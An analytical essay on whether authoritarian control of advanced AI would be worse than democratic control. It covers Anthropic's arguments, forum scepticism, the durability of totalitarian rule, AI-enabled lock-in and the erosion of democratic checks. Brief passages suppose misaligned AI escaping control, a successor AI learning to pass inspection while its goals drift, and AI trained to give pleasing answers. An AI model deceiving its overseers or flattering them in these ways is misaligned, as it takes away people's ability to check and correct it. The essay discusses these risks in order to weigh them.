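# Whether Authoritarian Control of Advanced AI Would Be Worse Than Democratic Control

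## The claim and what it compares

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy and the long-term future disagree about whether authoritarian control of advanced AI would be worse than democratic control. Many officials, researchers and company leaders in the United States assume that it would be. They use this assumption to defend keeping advanced computer chips out of China, supplying AI to democratic armies and intelligence services, and refusing to halt AI development unilaterally. Many sceptics agree that authoritarian governments treat their own citizens worse, but doubt that we can infer from this how the rest of the world would fare if any one government held the most capable systems. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China because they have the leading AI laboratories. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) rules China without competitive national elections.

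### The case from Anthropic

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, is a prominent defender of the claim. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", an AI system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. A government with powerful AI would not face those limits. He also writes that if only one state's military had such a system, that state could overpower all the others, which he compares to a war between humans and mice. If that state were repressive, the result could be a "global totalitarian dictatorship".

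Amodei responds to the objection that other countries would build defences by arguing that they would need AI of similar strength to do so. He fears that whoever is ahead may become very hard to catch, because each generation of AI helps to design the next. He adds that a balance of power would not remove the danger, since several blocs could hold each other off while each crushed dissent at home, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

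This last point complicates Amodei's case. If autocracies can entrench themselves without leading the world in AI, an American lead does little for the people living under them unless the United States is ready to use it against their governments. Amodei thinks a dominant coalition of democracies could "contain them and limit their AI totalitarian abuses". He also wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and most governments would react strongly to that.

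Amodei puts the stakes higher in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power, and compares a nation three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Because AI may also allow "potentially permanent" repression, he thinks it is even more important for democracies to be the strongest states or, failing that, for firm safeguards to prevent governments from using AI to repress people. This fallback is much weaker than the original demand, because a state without free elections could meet it by somehow binding itself not to use AI against its people, if such a state is possible.

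Anthropic presents its own version of the claim in *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. Its premise is that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for the technology, and that elected governments should be the ones to shape them. The paper focuses on the CCP as the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism". It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies set the norms. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

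Anthropic also argues against a close race because it pressures companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments hesitate to regulate. That seems right, but a large Chinese lead would relieve the same pressure. To show that the lead should be democratic, Anthropic needs the separate premise that Chinese laboratories take less care, for which it offers some evidence.

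The paper also describes an ongoing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. This fits poorly with Amodei's fear of a runaway lead. In an ongoing contest, a period of Chinese leadership would be bad but could end, whereas a runaway lead might be permanent. The strength of the claim depends largely on which picture is correct.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it competes with Chinese laboratories and supports policies that would hold them back, namely tighter chip controls and action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted the Chinese company DeepSeek alongside three to five American companies able to make models at or near the frontier. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor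 in whether the CCP can close the gap. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

A motive of this kind is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. People outside the company have reached similar views. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, says the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to work on safety. Amodei himself has not always pressed for speed. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower progress, though he still holds that not building the technology at all "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

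### Whom Amodei fears most

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power. He bases the ranking on their access to AI, their existing political power and their history of repression.

Amodei puts the CCP first. China is second only to the United States in AI and is the country most likely to overtake it. It has an autocratic government and already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. Amodei stresses that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. He puts democracies that are competitive in AI second. They normally have safeguards that stop the army and the intelligence services from turning on the population, but these work partly because such an operation takes many people, and with AI tools it takes very few. He likens democracies to an immune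 system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. Third are non-democratic countries that host large datacentres. Their governments could seize the datacentres but can't develop frontier models themselves. AI companies come last because they have the models, the expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users, but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

On this list, democracies with strong AI rank above most dictatorships as threats. North Korea is more repressive than China, but Amodei worries about it less because it has no significant AI industry. The size of a threat depends on both how badly an actor would use powerful AI and how likely the actor is to have it. The claim about types of government concerns only how the AI would be used, so testing it means comparing a democratic state and an authoritarian state with equally strong AI and asking which would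 leave the world worse off.

Amodei's support for arming democracies also has conditions. He regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as illegitimate for any government, and he would have democracies use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". So the strongest form of the claim compares an authoritarian state with a democracy that keeps to such limits, and a democracy that dropped them would be a harder case for him.

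### The doubters' question

In 2025 a contributor to an online forum asked, in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, whether anyone had written down a justification for that assumption. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work; "USG" is the US government.) The writer, a citizen of neither country, accepted for the sake of argument that AI would serve the national interest of whichever great power built it, and asked what life would then be like for a non-citizen under each. The writer saw no obvious reason to favor either side, and thought the CCP had the more intelligent governing class.

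Some replies defended the American side, arguing that the United States has a free press, courts and voters who can punish mistakes, and that information about accidents is more likely to get out there. One commenter objected that leading laboratories publish little wherever they are. Another expected the CCP to share the wealth from AI more equally, and someone replied that Xi Jinping, China's leader, has spoken against what he calls "welfarism".

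In the most useful reply, a commenter pointed out that hardly anyone gets to choose between AGI in America and AGI in China. A more realistic choice is between America reaching AGI 6 to 12 months before China and reaching it 3 to 6 months before. The value of a policy is therefore the difference between a democratic and an authoritarian future, multiplied by how much the policy changes the odds, minus the dangers it creates. So someone can firmly believe that authoritarian control would be worse and still think that racing is a mistake.

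Bauschard (2026) raises similar doubts in *The Race to What?*. He agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what leading means, in which capabilities, by how much and for how long. He also asks why, if AI becomes strong enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances, as Amodei assumes, the United States would still control it.

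### Terms

Regime type is the way a state is governed. Here it mainly means whether voters can remove their rulers in free elections and whether those rulers must obey courts and the law. A liberal democracy has free elections, independent courts, a free press and legal limits on government. In an authoritarian state, whether mild or harsh, voters cannot remove their rulers in free elections. A totalitarian state is an authoritarian state that tries to control nearly all of social life and thought. Personalist rule is authoritarian rule in which one person, rather than a party or an army, makes the main decisions. People arguing about AI often shift from "authoritarian" to "totalitarian", although most authoritarian states are not totalitarian. Amodei worries that AI would make it easy for an authoritarian state to become totalitarian.

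Regime type is also a matter of degree. Researchers commonly measure it with data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts to measure over 600 attributes of political life. It combines some of these into a Liberal Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. The electoral part covers the quality of elections and the freedoms of expression, media and association. The liberal part covers civil liberties, the rule of law and the power of courts and legislatures to check the executive. At the end of 2025 V-Dem counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies.

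China is among the lowest scorers. The United States had consistently scored 0.80 or higher, according to Pew Research Center. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies with US decline unprecedented* reports that its score then fell by 24 per cent in one year and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. V-Dem now classes it as an electoral democracy, a state that has free elections but, as Verfassungsblog summarises it, lacks strong checks and balances. Political scientists call this process backsliding, the gradual loss of democratic checks in a state that keeps holding elections. Expert ratings involve judgement, and V-Dem recalculates past years with every edition, but Pew found a decline in all three separate evaluations it examined. By V-Dem's measure, comparing China with the United States today therefore no longer means comparing an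 authoritarian state with a liberal democracy, though the gap between the two remains wide.

An AI winner is a state or group whose lead in advanced AI gives it dominant influence over the future. A winner might also have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no rival or coalition could resist it. Lock-in occurs when a set of institutions or values becomes nearly impossible to change for a very long time. Its most feared political form is stable totalitarianism, which is totalitarian rule over all or a large part of the world that lasts indefinitely. Misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The regime difference is the gap in expected value between a future shaped by a democratic AI winner and one shaped by an authoritarian AI winner.

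"Democratic control" can also mean several things. It could mean that voters decide, through elections, legislatures and courts, how a country uses its most capable systems. It could mean that a president or prime minister decides, with an automated army and few officials in a position to refuse an order. Or it could mean that a company in a democracy decides, because it owns the machines. Amodei fears having too few "fingers on the button", and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he doubts that it is safe to entrust AI fully to governments or to companies. The case for democratic control is strongest when voters decide. A president with an army of drones differs from an authoritarian party leader with one mainly in how they came to office and whether anyone can still dismiss them.

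### Four questions

The claim bundles together four questions, and the answers need not agree.

The argument for democracy is most direct on the question of how the winner would treat its own people. A government that must win elections has a reason to avoid abusing voters, and one that already runs a surveillance state has shown how it would use better tools. But a regime that shared the wealth from AI widely while silencing its critics could leave many people materially better off than a democracy in which a few owners kept nearly everything. How much that would matter depends on how much political freedom is worth, and on whether people without it could keep their share.

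Elections protect the winning country's citizens but give foreigners little protection, because foreigners cannot vote in them. The original forum question was how the winner would treat foreigners, and good treatment at home does not answer it. One commenter on the forum thought Americans at least argue about what they owe the rest of the world, while another saw a wish for global domination in the calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Critics suspect that the usual answer reflects simple national bias. Most people live in neither country, so this question matters a good deal in any impartial assessment.

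The winner, or the race to win, could also cause a disaster. A misaligned system that escaped control could be equally ruinous whichever government had paid for it. Regime type would matter only if it changed the odds of this happening, so one commenter on the 2025 post wanted to know which country's laboratories were more likely to build a controllable system before asking what its leaders would do with one. Pursuing a democratic lead could itself raise the risk of war. The forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which then arms in response. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), makes the related complaint that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave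 danger". Backing a democracy in the race could be wrong if it made war much more likely, even if the democracy would be the better ruler.

One of the four questions is whether anyone could later correct the winner's rule and values. It may be the most important, since a bad policy that lasts ten years does far less harm than the same policy made permanent. The replies on the forum argue that an American government faces elections every four years, so the country might change direction more than once before lock-in, while China might have no such chance. Democracy keeps this advantage only as long as elections can still remove the people who control the AI.

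## Why AI might make authoritarian rule permanent

Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Hitler's rule ended in its thirteenth year, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. If such governments always fail or soften, the world could wait out even a very bad one that won control of advanced AI. In *The totalitarian threat*, however, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) concluded that their short lives were largely accidental. He wrote long before today's AI and mentions AI only in a footnote, but he identified the obstacles to lasting totalitarian rule that AI would have to remove.

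### How totalitarian governments ended

Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and Caplan thinks Hitler would have ruled for life if he had followed the less aggressive foreign policy his generals preferred. Stalin and Mao were less expansionist, and both ruled until they died.

Stalin's and Mao's successors changed course. Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and denounced Stalin as a tyrant, which demoralised the party faithful. Other leading Communists removed him. But as that generation aged, reliable veterans of the Stalin years became harder to find, and in 1985 the party leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms grew into much larger ones. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power soon after Mao's death in 1976 and in effect privatised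 farming.

Caplan thinks totalitarian rule ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. He rejects the explanation, common in the West, that it collapsed because it did not work. Communist rule was most secure when it performed worst, while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. How long such a government lasts therefore depends mainly on succession.

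According to Caplan, a new leader would be less committed than the old one mainly because of contact with freer countries. People there were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A government can shut out the world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk.

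Another reason, according to a contributor to Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, is that a ruthless dictator gets rid of anyone almost as ruthless, so only milder people are left to succeed him. North Korea might be an exception because the ruling family can train its own heirs, although another contributor doubts that families are good at producing brutal heirs.

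A totalitarian state could stagnate safely if there were no freer countries left to compare it with. Caplan thinks this could happen under one world government, or in a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Caplan gives a 5 per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. His estimate falls to 3 per cent if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate and parents remain free to decide how to use it, but rises to 10 per cent if government extensively regulates the same technology. It is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the thousand years, and 25 per cent if only one country is left. Caplan admits that these figures are guesswork, but they vary 250-fold with the number of countries and only about threefold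 with control of the screening technology.

All this concerns totalitarian states. Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian governments have been quite durable, since many are prosperous enough that their officials can travel abroad without becoming demoralized. He includes China after Deng among them. Such governments may last a long time even without AI, but AI could make much harsher rule equally durable, or close off the ways in which milder authoritarian rule still ends.

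### What AI would change

History gives some support to Amodei's point that autocracies need people to carry out their orders. Stephen Clare (2024) points out in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that military leaders have sometimes undermined dictators by resisting orders they thought unjust or tyrannical. Refusal can also spread. A soldier who expects his comrades to obey has good reason to obey too, but once he thinks they may not, he has to consider which side will win. Autonomous weapons would remove this check by letting one person control whole armies. They would also reduce a ruler's need to keep soldiers and officials content.

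Authoritarian rulers do depend on human enforcers, but it is easy to exaggerate how much this has protected people. Stalin and Mao found enough people to carry out their orders. According to Caplan, the Soviet state after Stalin kept the country in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. Enforcers matter most in a crisis, when they are unsure the government will survive and it orders them to do something extreme. Even then, an obedient machine army helps only a leader who is willing to use it, and the leaders Caplan describes were no longer willing to rule the way Stalin had.

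AI could also find dissent earlier. Opponents of a government must talk to one another before they are strong enough to resist it, and AI could search far more of their conversations than human police could read. 80,000 Hours thinks this surveillance might make resistance impossible to organise. Caplan expects surveillance to matter less. He argues that totalitarian governments were already extremely stable while their leaders remained committed, and that the real threat is sceptics hidden inside the party, whom watching the public does little to expose. He suggested that future governments might find them with brain scans and genetic tests. AI might offer a cheaper method, if it could judge an official's loyalty from years of messages, meetings and decisions. Watching a few thousand candidates for high office could then do more to preserve a government than watching everyone else.

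The ruler's death is a harder problem. Caplan thought longer lives might solve it, since Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. Some rulers have tried to extend their lives. Kim Il-Sung of North Korea received blood transfusions from young Koreans, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could instead give an AI system control of the armed forces, surveillance and cybersecurity, with orders to keep pursuing his goals after he dies. The party would then no longer have to find a human successor who shared his convictions.

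The remaining check is competition from other countries. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could end that competition by force or threats. The state could then watch for anyone, at home or abroad, developing technology that might endanger it, and stop them early. That would be Caplan's worst case, in which no freer country is left to inspire doubt or to intervene.

AI might weaken outside pressure on an authoritarian state even if the state never conquers the free countries. Caplan argues that a closed state falls behind because it cannot learn from foreigners. If its own AI systems could do most of its research, it could isolate its officials and still keep up.

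### How an AI system could keep its goals

These arguments assume that an AI system could pursue the same goals for thousands of years. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's case that this century may decide the long-term future, and calls the blog's discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". At the time, the blog had only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel to rely on. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman make the fuller argument in *AGI and Lock-in*.

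The argument that AI might make authoritarian rule permanent starts with the claim that AGI would make it possible to record complex values in digital form, which computers can copy exactly. Copies decay, but error correction can repair them. For example, a computer could keep three copies of a file and regularly compare them. If each copy of a given bit (a single 0 or 1) has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each check, and the errors are independent, at least two copies of that bit will be wrong only about three times in a trillion. The computer can therefore nearly always restore the right value by going with the majority, and more copies make failure even rarer. This depends on the errors being independent. One bomb or computer virus could destroy all the copies together, so they would need to be kept far apart.

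Storing a goal is easier than making a powerful AI system follow it. In current models, training adjusts the same numerical weights that produce all of the model's behaviour, so a system that keeps learning might gradually change its goals. If the goals were instead kept in a separate file that learning never changed, protecting that file would be enough to preserve them.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how decision-makers could use AGI to preserve an institution. They would write a constitution for the institution and train an AGI to understand it, with the goal of enforcing it. They would give the AGI the power to do so and store copies of its weights in several places, so that they could later reload the original to check its successors. Human institutions have no equivalent, and judges argue about what a constitution's drafters meant,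 usually after the drafters have died. A stored AGI could answer new questions with the same understanding it had on the first day.

An old AI system may be unable to tell whether a much more capable successor has kept its goals, especially if the successor has learned how to pass inspection. The builders would also need to have given the original system the right goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If they got those goals wrong, careful copying would preserve the mistake.

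Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that institutions of this kind could easily become so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt them. Copies kept in separate places protect against local disasters, and a dominant institution could prepare for many larger ones. Intelligent action is a big exception, since it includes rebellion, sabotage and attack by a rival. The technical argument makes it plausible that a ruler who had already defeated every opponent could stay in power for a very long time, but it provides much less evidence about whether anyone could defeat them all.

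### How likely is it?

In an article for 80,000 Hours, Clare estimated the risk by multiplying three guesses. David Althaus, who has written about malevolent leaders, read the original result as about a 1 in 30,000 chance that a totalitarian regime would control the world indefinitely. 80,000 Hours changed the article after readers responded, and the later version gives a much higher figure for roughly the next century.

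| | Original version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 10%: someone invents AI that gives its controller a decisive edge | 25%: AI or other technology makes entrenchment possible |
| Intent | 3%: a totalitarian state invents it first, or the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian | 25%: a leader or group tries to entrench its rule |
| Success | 1%: the state entrenches its rule perpetually | 5%: the leader or group gains a decisive advantage and entrenches its rule |
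| Overall | 0.003%, about 1 in 30,000 | 0.3%, about 1 in 330 |

Each factor is conditional on the ones above it. None of them changed as much as tenfold, but together the changes raised the result about a hundredfold, so neither result deserves much confidence. The later result is close to Caplan's estimate, which would be about 0.5 per cent per century if spread evenly. This is weak corroboration, because Caplan was thinking mainly of countries merging over hundreds of years, and Clare was thinking of a breakthrough in AI.

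The success factor is the hardest to justify. One reader asked Clare why it should be as low as 1 per cent. 80,000 Hours now says that 5 per cent could be much too high or too low. It says it chose a low number partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, since most countries would have a strong interest in stopping a totalitarian superpower.

Althaus doubts that they would all act on that interest. Autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s, and he sees a loose alliance today among Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. Another commenter replied that these governments share no ideology and would probably drift apart if the United States withdrew, much as the Allies did after defeating Germany. Althaus thinks their shared hatred of Western democratic principles could hold them together as long as Western democracies have influence abroad.

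His larger disagreement is about which outcome to count. He accepts that a totalitarian government is very unlikely to control most of the future. But he thinks it considerably more likely, with a chance perhaps above 1 per cent, that a totalitarian or fanatical government will control a significant part of it and cause enormous suffering indefinitely. By his rough estimate, autocracies produce 20 to 25 per cent of the world's economic output. If they kept that share and did not reform, they would control a similar share of the future, unless other countries could dislodge them and thought it worthwhile.

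This extrapolation is naive, as Althaus says, because shares of output change a great deal over decades and many autocracies are far from totalitarian. He thinks most people in China are probably doing fairly well, leaving aside groups such as political prisoners and the Uyghurs.

Even so, his broader version describes the danger better. 80,000 Hours itself says that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future by entrenching itself in one powerful country. That country's government could buy, copy or steal the technology after someone else invented it. Clare's calculation leaves this route out because its last step requires a decisive advantage over rivals.

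### What could go wrong for the ruler

People under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news. Caplan blames this fear, along with the concentration of power, for some of the worst mistakes of the last century, such as Stalin ignoring overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade and Hitler declaring war on the United States. AI might help a ruler by reading raw reports that no frightened official had softened. It might also make the problem worse if its developers, fearing for their own safety, trained it to give pleasing answers. Bad information is most dangerous to a dictator while he has rivals who can exploit his errors. Even with bad information, a dictator can succeed at some projects. Stalin built nuclear weapons remarkably quickly by making them the overriding priority of the Soviet economy.

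The people around the ruler are a more serious obstacle. Someone has to train the AI system, maintain it and hold the credentials that control it, and those people could gain the power to decide who rules. Generals and party bosses who saw that they were about to become dispensable would also have strong reason to move against the ruler before AI could replace them, although they would have to plot under the surveillance they had helped to build. They would have more chances to act if the transition were slow, because a fast one might be over before they could agree on a plan.

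Rulers may not want to make an AI's goals permanent. A dictator who keeps the power to amend the AI's instructions can change his mind, and whoever inherits that power can undo his work, so the succession problem returns. To avoid this, he would have to make the instructions unchangeable, even by himself. Few rulers would want to bind themselves this way, though it might appeal to a very old one, or to a fanatic who feared his successors more than he valued his freedom to adapt.

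A ruling party also has reason to fear the AI itself, because it would be giving the system control over weapons and communications that it would never willingly give a general. If the AI were misaligned, it could end the party's rule in a way that helped nobody. A cautious party would keep people in charge of the weapons, but those people could still refuse orders. 80,000 Hours also expects competitive pressure to hand military decisions to AI if it proves faster than people. A party would then take the greatest risks while it still had rivals.

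Caplan also thinks that modern communications make it "highly implausible" for the first country with a breakthrough in AI to keep a monopoly long enough to reshape world politics. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that one state could use AI to conquer the world. It is much weaker against Althaus's scenario, in which several governments have similar AI and each uses it to secure its own rule.

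### Which steps need an authoritarian start?

Very few of the technical steps require a state that is already authoritarian. A machine army would obey an elected president as readily as a party leader, and error correction works equally well for any constitution. The original version of Clare's calculation required a totalitarian state, but its 3 per cent figure included a state that became totalitarian after inventing the technology. The later version refers only to "a leader or group". 80,000 Hours lists a separate route to the same result, in which someone uses advanced AI to undermine a democracy's institutions and the democracy collapses.

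Removing outside competition is also dangerous whoever does it. Caplan doubts that a world government could begin undemocratically, but he gives a 25 per cent chance of lasting world totalitarianism if the number of countries falls to one. He fears that a democratic world government could decay with no free country outside it. A democracy that used AI to dominate everyone else would create much the same danger, however good its intentions.

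An authoritarian leader is more likely than a democratic one to try to entrench his rule, and could do it sooner. He already has political police and censors, and no independent court or election could stop him. He may also have a stronger motive, since losing office can cost him his freedom or his life. A democratic leader would first have to disable the institutions that limit him, which would give others some chance to notice and resist.

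Democracies also handle succession better. A reader commenting on an Econlib post (2005) about Caplan's chapter called them "really good at succession". An elected government can replace its leaders without requiring each one to share the last one's beliefs. If it used AI to make something permanent, it might choose the rules for holding elections and amending laws, and later generations could still change most of what mattered to them. A totalitarian government would more likely preserve a doctrine and the people entitled to interpret it. Both would be lock-in, but the democratic kind would leave far more room to correct mistakes.

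Only people who can vote have that advantage. A reader of 80,000 Hours objected that its definition of totalitarianism may not cover a state that gives some freedoms to millions of people while mistreating 95 per cent of humanity. A democracy with permanent military superiority could fit that description while still holding elections.

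## Whether democratic checks would survive the same technology

Political economists have several explanations for why elected governments should treat their people better than dictators do. Most assume that rulers need the cooperation of many people. If advanced AI removed that need, a democracy that won control of it might lose the features that made democratic control preferable to authoritarian control.

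### Why elections should produce better government

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out selectorate theory, which assumes that leaders want to stay in office. The selectorate (S) is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition (W) is the smallest group whose support the leader needs. In a mass democracy, S is the electorate and W depends on the electoral rules, while in a dictatorship W may be a few generals or party bosses. Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as the rule of law.

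The paper's example is a leader who has $1,000 and needs either 10 or 100 supporters, but the same arithmetic works for a country. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion, and spending it all on clean water and honest courts would be worth $200 to each resident. If the ruler needs 10 supporters, each could get up to $100 million in cash, which they would much prefer to the water and courts. If the ruler needs 10 million supporters, the cash comes to only $100 each, and they would prefer the water and courts. The preference switches at 5 million supporters, where the cash comes to $200 each. The second ruler may be no kinder than the first, but the water and courts also benefit people who opposed him.

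The ruler with 10 supporters can also keep most of the money. A supporter who helps a challenger into office may find that the new ruler has no use for him, and his chance of keeping his place is W/S. If the ruler needs 10 people out of a selectorate of 1,000, that chance is 1 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, give a formula for the reward that keeps a supporter loyal. If there are only private goods, and supporters value them in proportion to their size, it simplifies to

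(R/W) × (1 − d) / (1 − d × W/S)

where R is revenue and d is how much a supporter values next year's reward relative to this year's. With d at 0.9, the ruler needs to pay each supporter only about $10 million a year, and keeps about $900 million.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that democracy is the worst system for leaders and the best for nearly everyone else. Democratic leaders last about half as long in office as autocrats. Elected leaders therefore have a constant motive to reduce the number of people they must please, and would need only a way to do so.

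The evidence for the theory is disputed. Clarke and Stone re-estimated the theory's main statistical results in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), and the most important ones disappeared. They attributed the apparent effect of coalition size to a biased method and to the overlap between large coalitions and democracy. The theory's creators accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. The dispute matters less for comparing regime types, because democracies could still govern better even if coalition size is not the reason. Time in office may also matter. In *Political Life Cycles* (2023), Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita find that public goods and freedoms shrink the longer a leader rules, though coalition size has a larger effect.

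Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, starts from the ruler's income instead of his supporters. Roving bandits steal everything and leave people no reason to produce. A bandit who settles down and expects to stay will steal less, and even pay for order and other public goods, because he gets a share of whatever people produce. If he expects to lose power soon, he goes back to confiscation. Dourado explains in *An Olsonian puzzle* that a self-interested majority would take less than even a secure dictator, because its members also earn their living in the economy they tax.

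For example, suppose a country would produce 100 units without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by one unit. A dictator who lives on taxes does best at a rate of 50 per cent, collecting 25 units from an output of 50. Now suppose a majority earns a third of the country's income and pays all the tax revenue to itself. It does best at 25 per cent. Doubling the rate would bring in about 6 more units of tax but reduce its members' after-tax earnings by about 10 units. A majority that earned half the country's income would not want to redistribute anything.

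Both theories cover only the people a ruler governs, so neither gives much reason to expect a democratic winner to treat foreigners well.

### Does public opinion bind dictators too?

The economist Ludwig von Mises defended democracy but denied that it leads to better policies. He thought every government must eventually follow public opinion, because unpopular leaders are removed either by election or by revolution. For him, the advantage of elections was that they remove leaders without bloodshed. If Mises was right, an authoritarian government that won control of advanced AI would eventually adopt much the same domestic policies as a democratic one whose people held the same opinions.

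Caplan (2008) rejects this in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*. In 1927 Mises cited as an example the Bolsheviks, who had given up their plans for collective farms because the peasants wanted their own land. A year later Stalin began forcing the peasants into collective farms. By 1933 he had almost eliminated private agriculture. Millions of people died as a result, but he stayed in power.

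Caplan thinks Mises confused wanting a revolution with being willing to fight in one. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that one more rebel might raise the chance of success from 0.53278 to 0.53279, while greatly increasing his own chance of injury. Even if everyone hates the ruler, each person may be wise to stay at home. Caplan adds that revolutions are dangerous even when they are certain to succeed, so if people expect a 10 per cent chance of dying, most will put up with anything they consider less bad than that. Voting out a government takes little effort or risk, so elected leaders have far less freedom to ignore the public.

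But Caplan accepts that policies often change little when a dictatorship ends. Elected governments in Chile, for example, made little effort to return to the socialist policies that preceded General Pinochet. He suggests this may be because dictators want growth for Olson's reasons, share the values of the society they grew up in, or rule for so long that people come to like what they are used to. He has doubts about the first explanation, because growth brings foreign contact that can undermine a regime, and a ruler who is already very rich may care more about ideology or vanity than about getting richer.

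Shared values do not depend on the threat of revolt, so they might restrain a dictator even if he had a robot army. But they offer little protection to minorities or anyone else whose values the ruler does not share. Mises thought that a tyrant needs willing followers, and that a minority with better weapons cannot keep those weapons from the majority for long. Autonomous weapons would undermine both claims, because a ruler could control them through their software.

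### When rulers need fewer people

All of these accounts depend on people being able to withhold something a ruler needs, whether votes, taxes, work or obedience. In selectorate theory, the winning coalition is the group whose support the leader needs in practice. A constitution may require a president to win half the votes, but if 20 people could keep him in office with an automated army after he lost, his winning coalition would be closer to 20.

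AI could change where governments get their money. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith distinguish taxes on people's work from "free resources", such as oil revenue and foreign aid, which a government gets whether or not its citizens are productive. A free press and freedom of assembly make people more productive, but also help them organise a revolt. A government that relies on taxes loses money if it suppresses these freedoms, while one with oil can afford to. In their tests, governments with large free resources responded to the threat of revolution by cutting public goods, and were more likely to become authoritarian. Governments without them tended to provide more public goods and to democratise.

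Taxes on a few highly automated AI companies would be much like oil revenue, because a government could rely on them instead of taxing most of its citizens. Such revenue need not ruin an established democracy, since Norway was democratic before it found oil and still is. But an oil state still needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, and AI could eventually replace them as well.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that democratic checks could weaken without anyone plotting to seize power. It distinguishes explicit control over the state, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because the state depends on them. Governments extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. If AI did these jobs, governments would lose much of their practical reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and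 content.

Competition between states and the promise of less crime, less petty corruption and better services would push governments to rely more on AI. According to Kulveit and colleagues, elections could continue while mattering less and less. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Citizens would find the resulting laws harder to understand, and AI surveillance would make it harder to protest against them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen in democracies and autocracies alike, so the difference between them might shrink even if no democracy formally collapsed.

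They suggest that dependence on citizens may align states with the public even more than elections do, but this is hard to establish. Pensioners pay less tax than workers and rarely serve in armies, yet governments spend heavily on them, in part because they vote. This suggests that people with no economic value to the state could still do well if their votes decided who governed. Olson's reasoning supports the same conclusion. In the tax example, a majority that earned nothing would choose the same 50 per cent rate as the dictator. Democracy would still differ because the money would go to the majority, but only as long as the government had to obey the vote.

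The scenario also requires AI to keep improving as people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, argues that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A slump caused by falling wages, or a public revolt against automation, could interrupt that progress while voters still had some power.
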